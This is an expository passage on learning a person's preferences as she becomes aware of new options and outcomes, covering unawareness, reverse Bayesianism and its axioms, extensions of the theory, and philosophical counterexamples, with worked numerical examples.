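# Learning human preferences while people become aware of new options and outcomes

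## What it means to become aware of something new

Preference learning means trying to infer what a person wants from what they say, choose or do, usually so that a machine can act on it. The person whose wants the machine has to learn and serve is called the principal. Most methods begin with a list of the principal's options and their possible outcomes, and then estimate how the principal ranks them. But people come across foods, treatments, side effects and jobs that they had never thought about, and what they want can change when they do.

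*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a woman who has never heard of turmeric. She does not much like soup and prefers fish. Then she tries a soup she loves, asks what is in it, and learns about turmeric. She decides it goes well with soup and badly with fish, and from then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish has turmeric.

Suppose a meal-planning system had watched her for a year beforehand and had stored the entry "fish over soup", a fair summary of everything she had done. The system could now keep the entry and add turmeric soup at the top, so that the order is turmeric soup, fish, plain soup. It could delete the entry, because "soup" will mostly mean turmeric soup for her from now on. Or it could lower its confidence in the rest of what it had inferred about her tastes and ask her. Cadilhac and colleagues think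 that the discovery changes her old preference as well as adding an option. Before it, she ranked every outcome in which she ate fish above every outcome in which she ate soup. Afterwards she prefers fish only when there is no turmeric in the house, so she has replaced a general preference with a conditional one. One could object that she still prefers fish to plain soup, so none of her old preferences has really changed. Whether the objection works depends on what the word "soup" covered in the old entry.

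### Unawareness, uncertainty and probability zero

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Under this deliberately broad definition, early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they had no concept of it, and someone who knows that jobs affect health is also unaware if she forgets about health while choosing a job.

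Being uncertain is different from being unaware. A diner who wonders whether the soup contains turmeric has thought of the possibility but doesn't know whether it is true. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes three degrees of ignorance. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can list them but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, she cannot list them all.

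The woman had never thought of turmeric soup, so it would be a mistake to model her as giving it a probability of zero, which is a strong opinion. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) draws this distinction for a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs that a contractor might face. A buyer who gave those costs a probability of zero would be certain that the contractor does not have them. The question "Have you considered...?" separates the two cases. Someone who has dismissed a possibility can answer yes and carry on as before, but someone who had never thought of it discovers it by hearing the question, even though the question contains no evidence either way.

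*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) satisfies a principle from the economists Modica and Rustichini, on which a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. A woman who has never heard of turmeric therefore cannot be certain that her soup is free of it, as she would have to be to assign probability zero to "this soup contains turmeric". Unawareness and probability zero can still be hard to tell apart from behavior. A person who thinks turmeric soup is impossible to get and a person who has never heard of it will both order the fish, so a system that learns only from orders cannot tell which of them it is serving.

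The standard mathematical model of knowledge also cannot represent unawareness. Economists usually represent what a person knows with one fixed set of states of the world, where an event is a subset of the states. Schipper gives a short proof, due to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, that nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. Suppose a person is unaware of an event E. Then she is presumably also unaware that she is unaware of E. When a person is unaware of something, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it. So she does not know that "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true. But nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular thing, so that statement is true in every state, and in these models people know whatever is true in every state. She therefore does know it, which is a contradiction. The usual solution is to give each person her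 own set of possibilities, which can be poorer than the modeller's.

### New acts, new outcomes, new links

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build such a personal set from the acts a person thinks she could perform and the outcomes she thinks could occur. Each state of the world assigns one outcome to every act. With *m* acts and *n* outcomes, there are *n* to the power *m* conceivable states, so two acts and two outcomes give four states.

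A person can discover a new act. Sound recording, one of Karni and Vierø's examples, gave people a way to hear a performance again later. A third act raises the number of conceivable states from four to eight. A person can also discover a new outcome. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) gives the example of beef eaters who learned of mad cow disease in the late 1980s. A third outcome raises the number of states from four to nine. Finally, a person can discover a new link between an act and an outcome she already knew separately. People knew about American football and about brain damage, and in the late 2000s they learned that one could lead to the other. The number of conceivable states stays at four, but the person now considers possible some states she had ruled out.

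Researchers differ slightly on whether discovering a new link counts as "growing awareness". Karni and Vierø reserve the phrase for new acts and outcomes, because in their model a person could always conceive of the link but thought it impossible. Chakravarty and colleagues use it for new links as well. The narrower usage fits better with the distinction between unawareness and probability zero, but the broader one may fit real people better, since it seems unlikely that most football fans had considered a link between the sport and brain disease and rejected it.

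A second distinction is between refinement, which splits the old possibilities into finer ones, and expansion, which adds possibilities outside them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a trip to the cinema. You do not know what is on tonight, but you expect a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German, which makes four possibilities. If you then realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, each of the four splits in two, and this refinement gives you eight. If you realise instead that the film could be a drama, this expansion adds two new possibilities to the original four. Real discoveries often involve both.

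The same discovery can count as a refinement or an addition, depending on what the person had been taking for granted. If "soup" in the old entry meant any soup, the woman's discovery is a refinement that divides soup into soup with turmeric and soup without it. "Fish over soup" then applied to turmeric soup too, and has turned out to be false. If "soup" meant only the soups she knew, turmeric soup is an addition and the old ranking can stay unchanged. It is impossible to tell from the stored entry which reading is right, and the woman could not have decided at the time, because she would have had to think about turmeric.

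### What ordinary learning can and cannot do

The standard theory of rational choice uses two quantities, utility and credence. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Credence is her degree of belief that something is the case, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each, and the theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

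Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of pests and must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. Her credence that the moth will eat it is 0.6 if there is a drought and 0.9 if there is not. She thinks a drought is as likely as not, so her overall credence is 0.75. With made-up utilities of 10 for eradicating the cactus, 0 for leaving it alone, and −2 for wasting money on a moth that fails, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, against 0 for doing nothing.

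Now she learns that a drought is coming. The standard rule for updating her credences is conditionalisation. After learning A, her credence in B becomes her old credence in A and B together, divided by her old credence in A. She sets her credence in every state where A is false to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Her credence that the moth will eat the cactus drops to 0.6, and the expected utility of releasing it drops to 5.2. Evidence can therefore change what a person prefers to do while her utilities stay fixed. Cadilhac and colleagues mention someone who prefers fish to meat only because she thinks it will lower her cholesterol; a new medical finding could reverse that preference without changing her tastes.

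Conditionalisation cannot add new possibilities. The conservationist's credence in A and B together is never larger than her credence in B alone, so if B starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever she learns. A possibility she has never considered does not even have a credence to rescale. She has not thought of the moth turning into a pest and eating native plants, and no news about droughts or cactuses will bring this into her calculation. When someone finds the moths on a native shrub, she cannot apply the rule, because she had no prior credence in that event to divide by.

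One response is to give every person a catch-all possibility, "something I have not thought of", with some probability above zero. A discovery then splits the catch-all into named parts, so every expansion is a refinement and the orthodox theory still applies. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general model. They doubt that anyone can grasp "all the other ways the world might be" well enough to have a credence in it, and they note that some people do not suspect that they are missing anything. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues instead that the argument against orthodox Bayesianism fails, and that the orthodox theory, which treats awareness growth as refinement, is particularly well suited to it.

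This dispute matters less than one might expect for a system that learns preferences. A catch-all can reserve some probability for surprises, but it carries no information about whether a surprise will taste good, or whether it will go well with soup but ruin fish.

### Reward models and the options a person chose from

Engineers usually fit a reward model to human judgements or choices rather than ask people for utilities directly. A reward model is a function that scores outcomes for a system to pursue. Engineers often show people pairs of outcomes and record which one they prefer. For any setting of the model's parameters, a choice rule gives the probability of each recorded answer. Fitting the model means finding the setting that makes the full set of recorded answers most probable. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a Bayesian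 version, which starts with a probability for each candidate setting, multiplies it by the probability that setting gives to the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The standard choice rule is

$$P(o \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(o))}{\sum_{o' \in C} \exp(\beta\, u(o'))}$$

Here *C* is the choice set, the options the person considered, and *o* is the one she picked. *u(o)* is the utility she attaches to *o*, and *exp* is the exponential function, which turns every score into a positive number. The sum in the denominator runs over all the options in *C*, so that the probabilities add up to one. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) uses the number β, which is zero or more, to measure how close to rational the person is. When β is 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. If fish has a utility of 2 for the woman, plain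 soup has a utility of 1, and β is 1, she picks fish over plain soup 73% of the time. If β is 3, she does so 95% of the time.

The rule takes *C* as known. This does little or no harm when a person compares two outcomes on a screen. In most other settings, as Freedman and colleagues note, the learner sees what the person did and has to assume what else she could have done, which can greatly affect what it infers. Suppose turmeric soup was on the menu all along and would be worth 3 to the woman if she knew about it. If the learner counts it as one of the options she considered, those same utilities make her choice of fish only 24% likely. The learner will then shift towards utilities in which she does not much like turmeric soup, because it treats a dish she never thought about as one she turned down.

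The rule also takes *C* and *u* as fixed. The comparisons she made before tasting turmeric came from a smaller choice set and perhaps from different utilities, and the formula doesn't specify how much they still count. A reward model that scores dishes by their features will extrapolate a score for turmeric soup from her lukewarm record on soup, without any sign that she has never judged the dish.

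A system whose principal can make discoveries therefore needs answers to three questions. The first is how beliefs should change when new possibilities turn up. The best-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. The second is whether the system should keep an old preference such as "fish over soup", replace it, or have treated it from the start as a default it could withdraw. The third is what the system should do in the meantime, when it has to plan tonight's dinner and the woman has heard of turmeric but not yet tried it.

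## Reverse Bayesianism: carrying old beliefs into a larger set of possibilities

The conservationist from the earlier example has learned that a drought is coming. Her credence is now 0.6 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.4 that the moth will die out and waste her money. Then a colleague asks whether the moth might eat native plants instead. She had never thought of this, and after some reflection she gives it a credence of 0.2. Her credences have to sum to one, so she has to lower the other two by a total of 0.2.

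Under reverse Bayesianism, it comes out of both in proportion. She multiplies each old credence by 0.8, so 0.6 becomes 0.48 and 0.4 becomes 0.32. She used to think that the moth was one and a half times as likely to eat the cactus as to die out, and she still does. If *P*₀ stands for her credences before the discovery, *P*₁ for her credences after it, and *E* and *F* for any two events she already considered possible, the rule is

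$$\frac{P_1(E)}{P_1(F)} = \frac{P_0(E)}{P_0(F)}$$

The name comes from running ordinary conditionalisation backwards. Conditionalising removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, whereas here the person adds a possibility and scales the rest down. If she later learned that the native plants were safe, conditionalising on that would restore her original probabilities, with her 0.48 becoming 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

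Karni and Vierø (*American Economic Review*, 2013) derive this rule from axioms about what a person would choose, rather than simply proposing it as sensible. Their derivation makes the rule more useful for preference learning, since a learner can observe choices but not credences.

### The states a person can imagine

*Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) illustrates the states in this model with an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He expects to be ready to compete either next month or next year, so there are four states. He could be ready next month whatever he does, next month only if he takes the drug, next month only if he doesn't, or next year whatever he does.

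If he realises that he might never compete again, the four old states remain and five new ones are added, in each of which at least one of his acts ends his career. If he instead hears of a third act, such as physiotherapy, each of the four old states splits in two, depending on whether physiotherapy would have him ready next month.

The athlete may think some of these states are impossible. If he is sure he can't be ready next month without the drug, only two of the original four remain. Karni and Vierø call the full list the conceivable states and the shorter list the feasible states. They infer the feasible states from his choices, counting a state as infeasible if he never cares what a bet would pay in it.

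To infer the athlete's beliefs, the theory also requires him to rank many acts he could never perform. These acts are bets on the states, and their prizes can be lotteries, meaning outcomes drawn with known probabilities. A real athlete has two or three options, but the theory assumes he can rank every bet one could write down about them.

### The axioms that link preferences before and after

At any one level of awareness, Karni and Vierø assume the standard axioms of expected utility. The person can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive. Mixing two acts with the same third act does not change which she prefers, and small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. A better prize in a state she considers feasible is always an improvement, and she is not indifferent among all acts. These axioms do not connect her preferences before a discovery with her preferences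 after it, so Karni and Vierø add axioms that do.

*Invariant risk preferences* applies to lotteries over outcomes she already knew about before her awareness grew. If she preferred one such lottery to another, she still does after learning of new options or outcomes.

*Awareness consistency* applies when any two bets on the old feasible states are extended to the larger set of states. If each bet still pays what it used to in the old states, and both pay the same as each other in every new state, she must rank them as she did before. The idea is that the new states give her no reason to prefer either bet, so they should not affect the comparison.

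The conservationist example shows how these axioms produce the ratio rule. Suppose one bet pays a prize worth 2 units of utility if the moth eats the cactus, and another pays a prize worth 3 units if it dies out. Each pays nothing otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the second 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so she is indifferent. After her colleague's question, both bets pay nothing if the moth eats native plants. Awareness consistency implies that she is still indifferent, and invariant risk preferences imply that the prizes are still worth 2 and 3 units. Twice her new credence that the moth eats the cactus must therefore equal three times her new credence that it dies out, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2.

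Karni and Vierø prove the general result that a person satisfies all of these axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, her utilities for the old outcomes stay the same (when measured on a common scale), and her probabilities for the old feasible states keep their ratios. A person who satisfies the axioms therefore carries over her tastes as well as her beliefs.

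Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, later proved that the invariant risk preferences axiom is redundant, because awareness consistency and the expected-utility axioms already imply it. A lottery that pays out in the same way whatever happens is a bet on the old states, so an axiom that fixes the ranking of all such bets also fixes the ranking of lotteries. Anyone who suspects that a discovery can change how much a person likes the old outcomes must therefore give up awareness consistency or part of expected utility theory, as well as invariant risk preferences. They then lose this derivation of the ratio rule, although the rule could still be true.

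### New outcomes, new acts and new links

Discovering a new outcome shrinks a person's old credences, but discovering a new act only divides them among finer states. Suppose the athlete had a credence of 0.3 that he would be ready next month whatever he did about the drug. After hearing of physiotherapy, he divides this 0.3 between two finer states, perhaps 0.2 for the one in which physiotherapy also works and 0.1 for the one in which it doesn't. Karni and Vierø use a separate axiom for new acts, *projection consistency*, under which he treats a bet on an old state and the same bet on its finer versions alike.

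*Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) points out that a new act cannot change how a person ranks her old acts, because the old acts still lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A new outcome can change that ranking. Releasing the moth had an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, against 0 for leaving the cactus alone. Suppose that damage to native plants, the new outcome, has a utility of −30. Releasing the moth now has an expected utility of 0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−30) = −1.84, so she prefers to leave the cactus alone. If a system had stored "release over leave" as her preference, that entry would now be wrong, even though she has kept all her old utilities and the ratio between her old credences.

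New links work like new outcomes, except that the person could already conceive of the states involved. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the doctors knew about bowls of water and about yellow fever, but gave no probability to states in which one led to the other. Once people understood the link, they had to give those states a probability above zero, which conditionalisation cannot do. The ratio rule takes that probability proportionally from the states people already considered feasible.

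The ratio rule also holds without expected utility theory, which is useful because many experiments show people departing from that theory. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø assume only that a person has definite probabilities and judges an act by the lottery it amounts to. She may care about things that expected utility leaves out, such as disappointment. In their example, she prefers a safe act, which always gives a middling outcome, to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. She then discovers that the safe act could also give the worst outcome, in a state where the gamble would give it too. Under their original axioms she must keep her preference, since the two acts do equally badly in the new state. Under the weaker axioms she can switch to the gamble, because the safe act no longer protects her from disappointment and the gamble offers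 a chance at the best outcome. Her probabilities keep their old ratios either way. So carrying over beliefs requires weaker assumptions than carrying over preferences between bets.

### How much probability the new possibility gets

The 0.2 in the conservationist's example was arbitrary. The ratio rule would also have allowed 0.01, which would give her 0.594 and 0.396, or 0.9, which would give her 0.06 and 0.04. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict this number, but they deny that this is a special weakness, because standard Bayesian theory does not supply a person's initial probabilities either. One has to infer those from her choices, and one can infer the new probability the same way after a discovery. This seems right as a defence of the theory's consistency, but in practice a reverse Bayesian needs a new number at every discovery, whereas a Bayesian needs to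 settle her initial probabilities only once.

When there are several new states, the rule also doesn't specify how to divide the new probability between them. Chakravarty and colleagues narrow this down by assuming act independence, which means that learning the outcome of one act wouldn't change the probabilities of another act's outcomes. The person then only needs to know how likely each act is to produce the new outcome, and can calculate the probability of each state by multiplying the probabilities of the acts' outcomes.

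Suppose, in a made-up example, that the athlete gives himself a 0.6 chance of being ready next month with the drug and a 0.5 chance without it. He then learns that his career could end, with probability 0.2 if he takes the drug and 0.1 if he doesn't. The chance that neither act would end his career is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so he multiplies his credence in each old state by 0.72. He gives a credence of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 to the new state in which the drug would end his career but he would be ready next month without it.

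| With the drug | Without the drug | Old credence | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | Next month | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Next month | Next year | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Next year | Next month | 0.20 | 0.144 |
| Next year | Next year | 0.20 | 0.144 |
| Next month | Never | – | 0.048 |
| Next year | Never | – | 0.032 |
| Never | Next month | – | 0.090 |
| Never | Next year | – | 0.090 |
| Never | Never | – | 0.020 |

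Act independence is doubtful here because the same injury has to heal whichever act he chooses. Chakravarty and colleagues accept that act independence often fails. They think the risk that fracking contaminates groundwater is plausibly independent of the risk that imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

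Without act independence the person also needs to know how strongly the acts are correlated. For a new act, the probability of a finer state is

$$P_1(s_j) = \delta_j\,P_0(s) + \rho\sqrt{\delta_j(1-\delta_j)\,P_0(s)\,(1-P_0(s))}$$

Here *s* is an old state, and *s_j* is the version of it in which the new act leads to outcome *j*. The overall probability that the new act leads to *j* is *δ_j*, and *ρ* is the correlation between that event and the old state. Suppose physiotherapy has an even chance of getting the athlete ready next month, and he assigns probability 0.3 to the old state in which he would be ready by then with or without the drug. If the two are independent, the state in which all three acts work has probability 0.15. If their correlation is 0.4, the probability is about 0.24, which seems more realistic for someone who heals quickly. Adding a new outcome requires even more information,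 such as the probability that his career would end whatever he did.

Act independence takes the probability of the new outcome under each act as known. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules that supply a probability of novelty themselves, for cases where a person samples things one after another and sometimes meets a new kind. In the most general rule he considers, the probability that the next item is new is

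$$\frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

where *T* is the number of items so far and *k* is the number of different kinds among them. The number *θ* reflects how much novelty the person expected at the outset, and *α* reflects how far past novelties make her expect more. A version from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan sets *α* to 0 and *θ* to 1. A diner who has had fish six times and soup three times would then give a probability of 1/10 to a dish she has never had, 6/10 to fish and 3/10 to soup. If the tenth dinner is something new, fish falls to 6/11 and soup to 3/11, so fish is still twice as likely as soup. Schipper shows that this whole family of rules satisfies reverse Bayesianism, though some other rules for predicting novelty do not. They are only as good as the comparison with repeated sampling, which suits dinners better than it suits moths.

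Someone who reserves probability for surprises can also avoid shrinking her old credences. In Schipper (2025), *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a person drawing balls from an urn gives 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some colour she has not seen. When she draws a green ball, she can divide the last 1/4 between green and colours still unseen, and leave red and blue unchanged.

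### Discoveries that rule out old possibilities

Karni and Vierø's original theory assumes that every state a person considered feasible before a discovery is still feasible after it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø drop this assumption, because some discoveries show that an old belief was wrong. In their version of the athlete's story, he starts out certain that he can't compete next month without the drug, and thinks he has an even chance with it. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it would mean rehabilitation, so he could not compete next month and might never compete again. The discovery adds a new outcome and rules out a state he had thought feasible, so he now sees that the drug he thought could only help him can only hurt him.

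Their revised rule keeps the ratios of credences only among states that are feasible both before and after the discovery. Suppose someone has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three states. A discovery rules out the state with 0.5 and adds a new one, to which she gives 0.2. The two remaining old states share the other 0.8 in their old ratio of 3 to 2, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. The revised axiom is weaker than awareness consistency because it covers only pairs of bets that also pay the same as each other in the states that the discovery rules out.

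The more old states a discovery rules out, the fewer ratios the revised rule can preserve. In the athlete's case only one old state survives, the one in which he is ready next year whatever he does. There is no ratio to preserve, so the rule does not constrain how he divides his credence between that state and the new one in which the drug ends his career. He also decides for himself which states to rule out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø note that many people took genetics to refute Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, while others thought the two were compatible.

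Timing can also matter. The athlete might first learn that the drug could end his career, and later realise that it also rules out competing next month. He could end up with the same beliefs as if he had learned both at once. But if he has to decide before the second discovery, he may take the drug because he still sees a chance of being ready next month. A system that advises him at that point would be relying on beliefs he is about to abandon.

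### Becoming aware and learning something at once

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, separates becoming aware of new possibilities from learning that some of them are ruled out, though the two usually happen together. In his example, a patient waiting for test results assigns credence 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to diseases B and C. His doctor tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that the test rules out the second. The patient had never heard of the variants, so he had no credence in the evidence "A, B or the first variant of C" and cannot conditionalise on it directly.

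Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, has two steps. The patient first extends his old credences to the finer possibilities without changing any of them. He might divide the 1/4 for C equally, with 1/8 for each variant. He then conditionalises as usual, setting the second variant to zero and scaling up the rest, which gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice.

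On Piermont's account, the patient obeyed reverse Bayesianism in the first step, and the ratio of A to C changed in the second because he received evidence. An observer who saw only his credences before and after both steps might conclude that he had violated it. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which a person becomes aware of something and learns nothing else. For an expansion, where the new possibility lies outside the old ones, Piermont applies the same test to the person's new credences conditional on the old possibilities.

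The intermediate credences can't be observed, but Piermont shows that the theory still limits how observable credences can change. If the evidence leaves two old possibilities intact, the ratio of their credences must stay the same. If it rules out part of one and leaves the other intact, the intact one cannot become relatively less likely. After the phone call, the patient could not think B more likely relative to A than before, or C more likely relative to either.

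But these constraints disappear when a discovery splits every possibility the person had in mind. Suppose the conservationist learns that the moth has two subspecies and that hers is the southern one. Each of her old possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it dies out, now has a northern and a southern part. If she thinks that southern moths make up a tenth of the cases in which the moth eats the cactus and nine tenths of those in which it dies out, her credence that it will eat the cactus falls from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. If she thinks the reverse, it rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. Both results are consistent with her old credences. The only remaining requirement is that whatever she considered impossible stays impossible. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift, and thinks that the theory is right to allow any response to it.

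### What a preference learner gains

Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with the traditional economics of consumer choice. They quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 called such a theory "remarkably empty" because even a complete map of someone's preferences among the old goods gives no information about their preferences once a new good is added.

Suppose a learner has worked out a principal's credences in ten possibilities, and she discovers an eleventh. Starting again would mean estimating ten independent numbers. If the ratio rule holds, the learner needs only one, which it can get by asking her to compare the new possibility with any one of the old ones. For example, if the conservationist says that damage to native plants is half as likely as the moth eating the cactus, her credences must be about 0.46 for eating the cactus, 0.31 for dying out and 0.23 for damaging native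 plants.

The old estimates of value are also still useful if the rest of the theory holds. Write *δ* for her credence in the new outcome and *u* for its utility. Releasing the moth is now worth

$$(1-\delta) \times 5.2 + \delta u$$

If the new outcome doesn't happen, releasing the moth still has the value of 5.2 that the learner calculated before the discovery. The learner can then work out which values of *u*, the utility of damage to native plants, would change its advice. If *δ* is 0.2, releasing the moth is still the better choice as long as *u* is no lower than −20.8. If *δ* is 0.01, it is still better down to about −515. The learner can't infer *u* from her past choices, so it has to ask her or find out in some other way.

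There are two main reasons for caution. First, the ratios may not stay fixed. Schipper constructs a case in which a person with even a tiny doubt about her old credences appears to break the rule. Second, the theory connects rankings of bets, while most systems observe only what people do. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, prove that after someone discovers a new outcome, the theory allows her to reverse her preferences among the acts actually available to her in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the outcomes. In his later paper Schipper replies that their objection applies to the way Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and outcomes, rather than to the ratio rule. That may answer the objection to the rule, but it doesn't help a system that has only watched the conservationist release moths. Such a system would have data showing that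 she used to prefer releasing them to leaving the cactus alone, but not the 0.6, the 0.4 or the 5.2, and whatever she did after her colleague's question would be consistent with the theory.

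## Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism and the replies to them

Karni and Vierø derived the ratio rule from axioms about choice, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational person ought to obey it. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, defends the rule with the example of a horse race. You think that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can enter, and you have worked hard to estimate their chances. At the last minute you hear that a third horse is running, about which you know nothing. Bradley holds that the ratio between Speedy's chance and Steady's should stay the same, however likely you think the third horse is to win.

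His argument has two main premises:

- Merely learning that a possibility exists does not change the balance of reasons between the old possibilities.
- If what you learn gives you no reason to revise a belief, you shouldn't revise it.

It follows that the old ratios stay fixed. The argument assumes that, after the discovery, you can tell which possibilities in your new set are the old ones. This is trivial with horses but hard in other cases. Critics have attacked this assumption as well as the two premises.

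### Discoveries that bear on the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how strongly a person's reasons favour one old hypothesis over another. In their example, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, physicists became more confident that the measured speed of light is the same however fast the observer moves, relative to the hypothesis that it varies. The example is not decisive, because the physicists also came to accept the theory, and a defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that their relative confidence changed because they accepted it, not because they became aware of it.

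Their everyday example is harder to dismiss. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Suppose you had given credence 0.9 to an affair and 0.1 to their being warm friends. You now give 0.6 to the party, which warm friends would plan, and multiply your old credences by 0.4. The affair falls to 0.36, and warm friendship rises to 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64. The ratio of affair to friendship therefore changes from 9 to 1 to 9 to 16.

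The same thing can happen when a discovery only splits the old possibilities. In the cinema example, suppose you began with a credence of 0.5 each in a thriller and a comedy. You then realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. This makes you think that the owner is rather simple-minded and would probably choose a film with easy dialogue, which you associate with thrillers. You now give easy dialogue a credence of 0.8, and a thriller a credence of 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas the ratio rule would have kept it at 0.5.

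One reply is that you were reasoning badly before, because you already knew what the owner was like and so should already have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had no way to connect the owner's character with the genre until you thought about the difficulty of the dialogue.

Bradley replies that a new possibility can prompt someone to make further inferences, which may change the old ratios, but that a theory should treat those inferences as a separate, later step. In the cinema example, becoming aware of the difficulty of the dialogue leaves the probability of the thriller at 0.5, and thinking about the owner then raises it to 0.62. Steele and Stefánsson had already considered and rejected this reply, because the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning with nothing to justify it.

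Bradley seems to have the stronger argument in the party example, because you had already seen your partner at the door, and the second step can use the party as a new explanation of what you saw. But the reply makes the rule very hard to test, since any change in the ratios could come from a later inference. Piermont's two-step theory at least limits the second step to conditionalising on evidence, whereas Bradley allows any reasonable inference. A system that asked you about tonight's film before and after the discovery would record credences of 0.5 and 0.62. To apply the rule, it would also need your credence after you had thought of difficult dialogue but before you had drawn any conclusions from it.

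The way a person hears about a possibility can be evidence too. Francetich and Schipper consider a buyer who learns from a contractor about costs she had not thought of. The contractor may have his own reasons for mentioning them, so if the buyer simply added every new cost to her beliefs, she could end up with beliefs that make no sense given his incentives. They therefore apply the ratio rule only to the costs that the buyer still cannot rule out after learning of the new ones. They don't regard this as a real restriction, because the rule never covered possibilities that a person has ruled out.

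### Whether there is a conservative way to change

The ratio rule appeals to many people because it seems to be the smallest change to one's beliefs that makes room for a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson argue that "smallest change" has no general meaning when awareness grows.

The idea does have a clear meaning in conditionalisation. The person becomes certain of what she has learned, and her credences conditional on it stay the same. This separates the beliefs that the evidence affects from those it doesn't.

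The closest equivalent for awareness growth is a principle they call Awareness Rigidity. Let *T*\* be the claim that one of the possibilities the person used to consider is true. Then for any old proposition *A*,

$$P_1(A \mid T^*) = P_0(A)$$

In the party example, *T*\* amounts to "there is no party". Your new credence in an affair, given no party, is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, as before. So the example violates the ratio rule but not this weaker principle. The cinema example violates both. Easy and hard dialogue together cover every film you had in mind, so *T*\* is certain, and the principle requires every old credence to stay the same, including 0.5 for a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that Awareness Rigidity fails for refinements, but leave open whether a rational person could violate it in an expansion.

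They explain this by arguing that awareness growth changes how a person understands her old propositions. In their model, a possibility is a list that marks each basic proposition she has in mind as true or false. When she adds a proposition about dialogue, every list gets longer, and "thriller" now covers a different set of lists. Since this happens to every old proposition, the model doesn't distinguish the credences that the discovery affects from those it doesn't. They infer that she need not hold any of her credences fixed.

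This argument works against a purely formal rule, but it doesn't show that you can never tell which credences should stay the same. The lists also get longer for propositions that have nothing to do with dialogue, such as whether the cinema will be cold, yet you could easily say that your credence in a cold cinema shouldn't change. You can often make this distinction, but you rely on your opinions about what is relevant to what, so a system that has only your old credences can't identify which ones should change.

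### Which old belief to carry over

Another objection is to the assumption that you can recognise your old possibilities among the new ones. In one example, you are staying with Bob, a tenant in a flat where his landlord also lives, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

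Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that the ratio rule now gives zero probability to the other tenant singing. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" used to be equally likely, so the rule requires them to remain equally likely. Limiting the rule to beliefs that exclude each other gives the same result. "Landlord" and "tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so they stay at 0.5 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

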